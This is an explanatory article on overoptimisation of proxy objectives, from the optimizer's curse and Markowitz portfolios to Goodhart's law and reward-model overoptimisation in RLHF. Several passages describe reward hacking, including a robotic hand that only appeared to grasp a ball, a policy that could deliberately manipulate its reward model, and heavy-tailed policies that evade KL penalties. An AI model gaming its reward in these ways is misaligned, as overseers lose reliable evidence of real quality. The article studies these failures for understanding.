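# Overoptimisation of approximate objectives in financial models and learned reward models

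## Background: true objectives, approximate objectives and optimisation

Overoptimisation is the pursuit of an approximate goal past the point where it serves the real one. People who choose among many options can seldom directly measure what they want, so they rank the options by an estimate. Every estimate has errors, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find options whose estimates are too high. Economists have written about versions of this problem since the 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers encountered it again when they began training language models on learned scores of quality.

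Suppose an investor has ten years of returns for several hundred shares. A program uses them to estimate how much each share will earn and how risky it is, then finds the mix with the highest estimated return at a level of risk the investor can bear, and the investor buys it. The calculation can't distinguish a company that had a lucky decade from a good one, so the lucky company gets a high estimate and a large place in the portfolio.

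The AI case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They wanted good summaries, but only human readers can judge those, and human reading is slow and expensive. So they collected human judgements, fitted a second model to predict them, and trained the summariser to score well on the second model. Readers preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human examples.

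The *true objective* is what the investor or designer wants, such as future wealth or a summary that serves its reader. The *proxy objective* is the measurable stand-in, such as the estimated return or the reward model's score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone optimises the proxy, which can be measured by the number of options searched or the distance a system has moved from where it started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use *overoptimisation* for the case where there is so much pressure on the proxy that its score keeps rising while the true result gets worse.

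Overoptimisation occurs only when a less thorough search would have left the investor better off. Returns can fall short of expectations without it. An investor who expected 12% a year and earns 8% may still hold the best portfolio available. This shortfall is called the optimizer's curse, and it arises even when every estimate is unbiased.

### How an investor chooses a portfolio

The standard method goes back to a 1952 paper by Harry Markowitz. *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as two steps. First, the investor forms beliefs about each asset's expected return and about the covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair of assets moves together. Second, an optimiser finds the division of money among the assets that has the highest expected return while keeping overall variance under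 a chosen cap. Co-movement matters because two risky assets that seldom fall together can be steadier in combination than either would be alone.

The second step finds the exact best answer for the numbers it is given. In 1963 this took an IBM mainframe 33 minutes for a problem with 100 assets, and today it takes microseconds. But faster computers don't make the first step more accurate, so some critics call the whole method "estimation-error maximization". Boyd and colleagues agree that this is true of naive versions, such as one that plugs in plain averages over a recent window of returns. They think standard techniques, such as a limit on borrowing or a penalty on extreme positions, deal with the problem. These techniques worsen the result in-sample (on the data used to make the choice) but, if done well, improve it out-of-sample (on data the optimiser didn't use).

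### How a language model learns from a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the Reddit summaries, starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. Researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and they call the version before reward training the *reference policy*.

First, people compare outputs. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user asking who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious. The recorded label does not show which of these qualities led to the choice.

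Next, the designers fit a *reward model*, which gives each output a single number. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If two summaries have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is about 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

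Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its score, less a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the new policy's outputs are typically $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely under it as under the reference policy, the divergence is about one nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores were more likely to be meaningful.

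Liu and colleagues give a simple exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Raising an output's score by $\beta$ therefore multiplies its probability relative to other outputs by $e$. Any errors in the score affect the probabilities in the same way.

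*Best-of-n* is a far simpler optimiser that needs no further training of the policy. It samples n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. An analyst who tries n trading rules on past prices and keeps the most profitable is doing the same thing. The optimisation pressure is set by n, which Gao and colleagues convert into KL divergence as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. A thousand samples give about 6 nats and 60,000 give about 10, so each further nat takes more samples than the last. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because in their experiments reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for a similar change in score.

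Even a perfect reward model would only reproduce the labellers' choices, which are also a proxy for the true objective. In the Reddit work, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a test set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the labellers had no precise standard to match. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced their lead over the human-written ones by about five percentage points. Gao and colleagues recall a starker case from 2017, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

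### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968, helped to estimate how much money people and firms would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. According to *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), the relationship looked quite stable, including for £M3, a broad measure that counted interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that if the demand for money was predictable, interest rates alone could control it.

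The limits ended in 1971, and the equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on deposits. At the height of the boom, some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide.

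In a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short first-person account, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" and a "jocular footnote", and says it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

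The best-known version is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. It closely follows a line by Keith Hoskin, which *Building less-flawed metrics* quotes as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's sentence spreads easily because it leaves out the statistics, which also makes it hard to test. It doesn't specify how or how quickly a measure becomes bad, or whether anyone has to be gaming it.

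### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and notes that they often occur together.

*Regressional* failure requires only noise. If the proxy equals the true value plus a random error, then selecting for a high proxy selects for both a high true value and a high error. The lucky company in the investor's portfolio is an example. For reward models, Gao and colleagues consider the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. True quality then rises, on average, in fixed proportion to the score. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any lead in score is real, so more optimisation keeps helping. Regressional failure of this kind therefore cannot produce overoptimisation. If true quality starts to fall as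 optimisation continues, either the noise has a different distribution or another mechanism is responsible.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation reaches a range where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Answer length is the standard example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length well beyond the range it was trained on. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies in some of their other experiments produced very long answers where a short one would have been better. The closest parallel in portfolio choice arises when the returns of two assets have been almost perfectly correlated. A large bet on one, offset by a large bet against the other, then appears nearly riskless. The optimiser will take huge positions to exploit a small estimated difference in return, and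 a small error in the covariance matrix can lead to heavy losses. Boyd and colleagues attribute the method's sensitivity to nearly degenerate matrices like this one.

*Causal* failure happens when acting on the system changes the link between the proxy and the goal, or when the proxy was correlated with the goal but never affected it. £M3, for example, had tracked incomes under one set of banking rules, and the authorities changed the rules because of that record. In a reward model, length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no more informative. Extremal failure can look much the same but needs a different fix. Comparisons that include very long answers would correct a reward model that had extrapolated too far, while correcting a spurious link requires comparisons in which length varies and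 content does not.

The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with its own goals. For example, lenders use statistical models to predict who will default, and borrowers want to look safe. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a lending problem in which a statistician publishes a prediction formula and people can then alter its inputs at some cost. The more weight the formula gives an input, the more people gain by falsifying it. With a reward model, the other agent would be the policy itself, once it could work out how the reward model behaves and deliberately manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not carry over to systems that could.

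### What each kind of evidence can establish

The fixed proportion between score and quality is a mathematical result that depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. Whether real errors are normally distributed is an empirical question.

In a simulation or controlled experiment, researchers know the true objective because they set it themselves. A financial economist can choose the true returns and risks, give an optimiser only a sample drawn from them, and check how the chosen portfolio really performs. Gao and colleagues similarly replaced human judges with a *gold reward model*, a fixed model of six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then measure both the proxy score and the "true" score at every stage of optimisation, which would have cost far too much with people. However, the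 experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what humans really want. The gold model and the smaller models also share a design, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

Field records concern the real objective and real stakes, but many things change at once. Britain had a property boom and sharply moving interest rates in 1972–73, and critics blamed the surge in money on lax policy, which would explain it without any law about targets. Goodhart's best reply is that the equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, continued to hold in the same economy through the same shocks. That counts against any explanation that would have disturbed all measures of money alike. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of steering by £M3 from the effect of lifting the lending limits, because the Bank did both at about the same time.

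## Theory: why the option that scores best is overrated

The optimizer's curse is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repeated studies. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the recommended option is still worth zero, so a client who believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

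The overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, the best-looking of three equally good projects will look, on average, about $850,000 better than it is. The overestimate also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. It averages 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 3.24 with a thousand.

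Equal options are the worst case. When one option is clearly better than the others it usually wins on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler show this by spacing the true values of the three options evenly and leaving the errors as they were:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
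| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The last column comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrects their earlier paper. A mistake in the original simulation had made the curse look much milder. At a gap of 1, for example, the earlier paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The old numbers still appear in teaching material.

Errors that all the options share do less damage. Suppose an oil company compares several plans for developing one field, and every plan relies on the same estimate of the field's oil. If that estimate is too high, all the plans look better than they are, but none gains an advantage over the others. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overestimated, and the analyst will then pick an overestimated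 one. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the expected disappointment is zero.

### The general result

Call the true values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and the estimates $u_1,\dots,u_n$. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is really best. Then

$$u_k-v_k\;\ge\;u_m-v_k\;\ge\;u_m-v_m$$

The first step holds because $k$ has the highest estimate, so $u_k$ is at least as large as $u_m$. The second holds because $m$ has the highest true value, so $v_k$ is no larger than $v_m$. Now hold the true values fixed and average over the possible errors. The estimate for $m$ is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, which leaves

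$$\mathbb{E}[u_k-v_k]\;\ge\;0$$

This short proof appears in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and in a blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which adds that the expected disappointment is zero only if the analyst is certain to choose the best option. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors, and only the estimate for the truly best option has to be unbiased. Even if all the other options were underestimated, the expected disappointment would not be negative.

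In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the mistake is in the forecast, although "curse" suggests a bad decision. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently published a similar analysis for decision trees in 2007. In a decision tree, an analyst averages over many situations, each with its own choice, and every choice adds a little to the overestimate of the whole tree's value.

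### Capital projects and oil leases

Economists and engineers knew of the effect long before it had this name. In finance it goes back to a two-page note, Brown (1974), *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates*. According to Rasmusen (1992), Brown and later Smidt noticed that a firm's forecasts for the projects it adopts will look overoptimistic, because projects with low forecasts never go ahead. A firm that audits its finished projects may therefore conclude that its forecasters are optimists, when it has only screened out the projects they underestimated. In their 1984 work on organisations, Harrison and March called the difference between the result and the forecast "postdecision surprise", a term Smith and Winkler adopted.

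The best-known related effect is the *winner's curse* in auctions. Three engineers at the oil company Arco, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described it in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to prevent a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and then had budget trouble for a couple of years. They argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil under it. Even if a company's estimates are right on average across all the tracts it bids on, they will be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) modelled the argument formally and found that it held much more generally.

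When the options are equally valuable, Smith and Winkler's problem, in which one person estimates the value of many things, has the same arithmetic as an auction in which many people estimate the value of one thing. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that if everyone bids their own estimate, a bidder who knows the exact value beats nine rivals only when all nine underestimate it. If each rival is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, that happens about once in 500 auctions.

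Low returns on oil leases are weak evidence for the winner's curse, since oil prices and geology also affect them, and economists have argued about how often experienced bidders succumb to it. A classroom demonstration from Thaler (1988) isolates the effect better. An economics teacher auctions a jar of coins to the class. Very probably, the average bid will be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will be above it. Since the students bid too low on average, general overenthusiasm can't explain why the winner overpays.

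### When the options really differ

Most searches are for something that some options have more of than others. Let the proxy score be $U=V+X$, where the true value $V$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error $X$ is independent of it and normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. For normal variables, the best guess of $V$ from $U$ is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $U$. The covariance is 1 and the variance of $U$ is $1+s^2$, so

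$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U]=\frac{U}{1+s^2}$$

This is the fixed proportion between score and quality mentioned earlier, which is a half if $s=1$ and a tenth if $s=3$. Gao and colleagues show that the same proportion holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within narrow bounds.

The table gives averages for $s=1$ as the search gets wider:

| Options searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option available |
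|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles the overestimate, from 1.09 to 2.29, but it also roughly doubles the true value of the winner. Someone who stopped at ten options because the scores were becoming less believable would get about half the true value on average. In this model, more search always increases the winner's true value on average, though that can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

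Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people often confuse. They study firms that test several versions of a product in a randomised experiment and adopt the most successful, but their definitions also apply to the table. With a thousand options, the winner's score exceeds its own true value by 2.29 and the true value of the best available option by 1.34. The difference, 0.95, is the *regret*, which is how much more the best option would have been worth than the one chosen. Only the regret measures how good the choice was. In their simulations, picking the option with the highest raw average led to low regret, even where that average was a badly inflated forecast of the option's value.

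An inflated forecast does harm when someone compares the winner with an alternative that did not go through the same selection. Suppose adopting the winner costs 3 units. A winner that scores 4.58 appears to bring a gain of 1.58 but on average brings a loss of 0.71, so doing nothing would be better. The firms that Berman and colleagues study face this problem when they already have a well-tested product and must decide whether a new version justifies the cost of switching. Investors face it when they have picked the strategy that looks best and must decide how much to put into it.

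### Correcting the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about the option's true value. The analyst specifies a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for the true values before the study, and how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior* distribution for each option, and the analyst ranks the options by their posterior averages. In the normal example, this divides every score by $1+s^2$. The winning score of 4.58 becomes 2.29, which is the winner's average true value.

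This works because the correction comes before the choice. Let $w_i$ be the posterior average of option $i$'s true value given all the estimates, and let $k$ now be the option with the highest $w$. The estimates determine $k$, and the average true value of $k$ given those estimates is $w_k$ by definition, so the expected disappointment is zero for every possible set of estimates. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the analyst knows the estimates and not the true values, and so needs a figure that is right on average for a given set of estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that choosing by posterior averages gives at least as high a true value, on average, as choosing by raw estimates.

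The same post raises a puzzle. A very wide prior hardly shrinks the estimates, so the corrected ranking is almost the same as the raw one, yet only the raw one is supposed to disappoint. This is explained by the proof's averaging over true values drawn from the analyst's own prior. If the true values really were that widely spread, the best option would be so far ahead that it would nearly always win, and there would be almost no curse to correct. The guarantee no longer applies if the values are in fact bunched together.

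Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, as before, but the analyst believes the figure for the true values is 2. The analyst then keeps 80% of each score instead of the correct 50%. For the top-scoring option of a thousand, the average forecast is 3.67 and the average true value is 2.29. An analyst who is right about the true values but thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 also keeps 80%. The analyst can't fully check these assumptions from the spread of the scores, which depends only on the sum of the two variances. That requires separate information about the errors, such as repeated measurements of the same option.

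Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, say in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when the same data are also used to select the winner. In the example just given, the wrong prior makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change which option the analyst picks, because multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves them in the same order as multiplying by 0.5.

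Splitting the data avoids the need for a prior. The analyst chooses an option using one half and estimates its value from the other. This estimate is unbiased because the second half had no influence on the choice, but the choice is worse because it uses only half the data. With $s=1$ for the full data, each half has twice the error variance, and the average true value of the top scorer among a thousand options falls from 2.29 to 1.87.

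Reinforcement learning uses a version of this idea. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate of an action's value using its highest estimate among the actions available at the next step. That highest estimate tends to be too high, and the update passes the error back to the earlier step. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best action with one and takes that action's value from the other. In van Hasselt's experiments, Double Q-learning converged faster than ordinary Q-learning.

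### Options measured with different precision

If every option has the same prior, shrinking all the estimates equally never changes their ranking, but shrinking them unequally can. Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, imagines a government programme that runs trials of two thousand health interventions. Their true qualities all come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials (the precise ones) and 3 in the other half (the noisy ones). The interventions with the highest measured results nearly all come from the noisy trials. But an official should shrink a noisy result to a tenth of its measured value and a precise one to half. After that correction, the top ten will almost certainly all come from the precise trials. Even if the interventions in the noisy group were better on average by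 one standard deviation of true quality, the one with the highest corrected result would usually still come from the precise group.

A reader's comment on another blog post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives a small example. Each of ten boxes of gold coins has a label estimating how many it holds. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

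Correcting for unequal noise requires knowing which estimates are noisy. Neyman also considers a case where the official knows that half the trials have larger errors but can't tell which half. A higher result is then evidence of both a better intervention and a noisier trial. Over part of the range the second effect is stronger, so expected quality falls as the result rises, from about 0.64 for a result of 2.5 to 0.52 for a result of 4.5. Above that, expected quality starts to rise again, because the trial is already almost certain to be a noisy one and a higher result adds little further evidence of noise.

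### Goodhart's curse

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the optimizer's curse combined with Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, states that a powerful agent optimising a proxy $U$ in place of the true values $V$ "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". The agent does this without malice or intention, by looking for large values of $U$, which are disproportionately found where $U$ is too high. A more powerful agent searches more options, so it should find larger errors.

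The normal example supports the literal claim, since the winner's average error rises from zero with one option to 2.29 with a thousand. But the winner's average true value rises by exactly as much, so larger errors need not mean a worse result. The Arbital article includes this objection, credits it to Scott Garrabrant, and acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

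An example from the same article shows one way the true result can get worse. An agent chooses among ten actions using estimates of their value, and the errors in those estimates are normal and unbiased. Five actions are worth \$10 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of \$100. An agent that picks at random averages −\$5. If it compares one good action with one bad one and picks the one with the higher estimate, it averages about −\$1.50, so a little selection helps. If it compares all ten, it picks a bad action about 90% of the time and averages about −\$17. This overoptimisation arises because the worst actions also have the least reliable estimates. An agent that knew the size of the errors would discount the second group's estimates almost entirely and take one of the good actions. Reward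 models could plausibly have the same weakness if their scores are least reliable for strange outputs and strange outputs are mostly bad.

Yudkowsky's second claim is that the Bayesian remedy only moves the problem to the prior, because a wide enough search will find the prior's flaws too. For example, suppose someone wants the coin that lands heads most often, and already has one known to do so 90% of the time. All the other coins are fair, but the chooser doesn't know that and starts by treating every frequency of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chooser flips each of them ten times and updates by Bayes' rule. A coin that lands heads all ten times gets a posterior average of 11/12, or about 92%, so the chooser prefers it to the 90% coin. With ten fair coins to test, this happens about 1% of the time. With 5,000, it happens more than 99% of the time, so the wider search almost always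 leaves the chooser with a worse coin, one that lands heads half the time.

An analyst could have detected this particular flaw by using the pooled results to adjust the prior. Across 5,000 coins, the number of heads would cluster around five out of ten, as it does for fair coins. Smith and Winkler suggest this kind of prior, called a hierarchical prior, for when the analyst is unsure which prior to use. It depends on having many similar options whose results are evidence about one another.

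Pooling can't help when the target being estimated is wrong. Yudkowsky distinguishes the agent's current estimate from the formal target it is learning, and both from what people want. As the agent gathers evidence, its estimate should approach the formal target, and the part of the curse caused by estimation error should shrink. More evidence doesn't narrow any gap between the formal target and what people want. For example, if human labellers consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, collecting more of their comparisons won't remove that bias.

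## Theory: how the distribution of errors decides whether optimisation does harm

Whether a wider search keeps helping depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. When errors are normally distributed, a wider search finds options with larger errors and higher true values in fixed proportion, so it keeps helping. With other kinds of error, the true value can stop rising or fall back as the search widens.

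Suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. Each option's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and a buyer considers only the options that score above some threshold. The table shows what share of those options are good under three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. An exponential error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and a power-law error, which is never below 1, exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. All three vary by about the same amount.

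| Score above | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the same threshold, a bad option needs an error one unit larger than a good option does. With normal errors, the larger error becomes relatively rarer as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 5, it is about 110 times rarer than the smaller one. With exponential errors, it is always 2.7 times rarer. With power-law errors, an error above 100 is only 3% rarer than one above 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the option is good. A buyer who raises the threshold from 2 to 100 rejects nearly every option, and those that remain are only slightly more likely to be good than bad.

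*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for independent errors and true values with an upper limit. With normal errors, the expected true value rises to that limit as selection gets stricter. With exponential errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, it returns to the average of all the options.

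If true values have no upper limit, their tail matters too, as the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains. Suppose the true value and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and they add up to a score of 10. A split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, so high scores come from a mixture of true value and error. With heavy tails, one huge value is more likely than two large ones, so a high score comes almost entirely from one or the other. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the high score nearly always comes from error, and very strict selection leaves the expected true value where it was before selection. The post calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

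### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, express the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine the correlation between the measure and the goal among the options with the highest measure. They call it *weak* Goodhart when this correlation is about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it is negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

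Exponentially distributed discrepancies give the weak version. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero once the threshold passes 1. The average value of the goal then stays at 0.90 if the discrepancies average 0.1, and at 0.66 if they average 0.5.

When the discrepancies follow a power law, the correlation turns negative. Errors above a high threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. If the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, for example, errors above 10 average 15 and errors above 20 average 30. An option with a low goal needs a larger error to get into the top group, so its error tends to exceed the required size by more. The highest measures in the group therefore belong disproportionately to its worse members.

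El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this case. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of $\rho$ over all the options, selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. That fraction is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal has an upper limit. When the goal has a power-law tail too, harm may begin only under much stronger selection. In one of their examples, it starts at about the top one in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, the measure becomes almost perfectly correlated with the goal at the very top.

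The correlation test can also indicate harm where there is none. When the goal and the discrepancies are both normally distributed, the correlation within the top group slowly falls to zero, although the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign*. They use "strong" more narrowly, for a goal that falls to its lowest possible value. By their definitions the power-law case above is only weak, because the goal falls only to its average.

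Independent errors can never make selection worse than picking at random. A better option needs a smaller error to pass the threshold, so it always has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one. Optimisation can lose everything it gained, but it can end up below the starting point only if the errors depend on the true value.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Designers add a KL penalty to keep a policy where the reward model's scores are reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails when the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. In that case, for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

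The proof constructs such a policy. With a small probability $q$, the new policy draws from only those outputs whose proxy score $U$ exceeds $t$. The rest of the time it behaves like the reference policy. Always drawing from the high-scoring outputs would have a KL divergence of $\ln(1/P(U>t))$, where $P$ is the probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is convex, so doing it a fraction $q$ of the time costs at most that fraction:

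$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\; q\,\ln\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

The average proxy score rises by roughly $qt$ or more. If the designer allows a KL budget of $D$, the policy can therefore gain about

$$\frac{D\,t}{\ln\left(1/P(U>t)\right)}$$

Suppose $P(U>t)=1/t^2$, the budget is 0.1 nats and $t$ is one million. Then $\ln(1/P(U>t))$ is 27.6, so $q$ can be about 0.0036, and the average proxy score rises by more than 3,600. The policy behaves as before more than 99.6% of the time, so the true value barely changes unless the outputs in the remaining cases are extraordinarily good or bad. If $t$ is one billion, the same budget allows a gain of about 2.4 million.

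This cannot happen with light tails. If $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the gain is about 0.1 for every $t$, and with a normal tail it shrinks as $t$ grows. The trick works only if the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, that is, if the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

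The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the budget, but not that training would find one. In the example with $t$ at one million, the reference policy produces such a score about once in a trillion samples. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs, and that anyone watching the scores would easily notice them. The post originally called it "impossible" to tell such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions, but this was changed to "difficult" after the objection. The reply added that future training methods might be harder to inspect.

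Putting an upper limit on the score also blocks the construction, but it can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward in both directions leaves the system with no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a small reward model, under a KL penalty, and judged the results with a stronger reward model. In some runs they made the tail of the scores heavy by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. In those runs the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

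Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would choose the same outputs before and after. Gui and colleagues prove that the result of best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the outputs. The tail of the score distribution therefore matters for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where a huge score has a huge influence. For best-of-n, it matters only whether the outputs ranked near the top are really better.

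### Errors that depend on the true value

Several of these results assume that errors are independent of true value, but almost nobody in this debate thinks they are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of using an AI system to write research plans and keeping those that people rate highly. Ambitious or complicated plans have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to judge. Sometimes the dependence helps, since a formal proof can be both valuable and easy to check. Dependence can also follow from the arithmetic, because the error is the score minus the true value. If the score were unrelated to the true value, the error would on average be lowest where the true value was highest.

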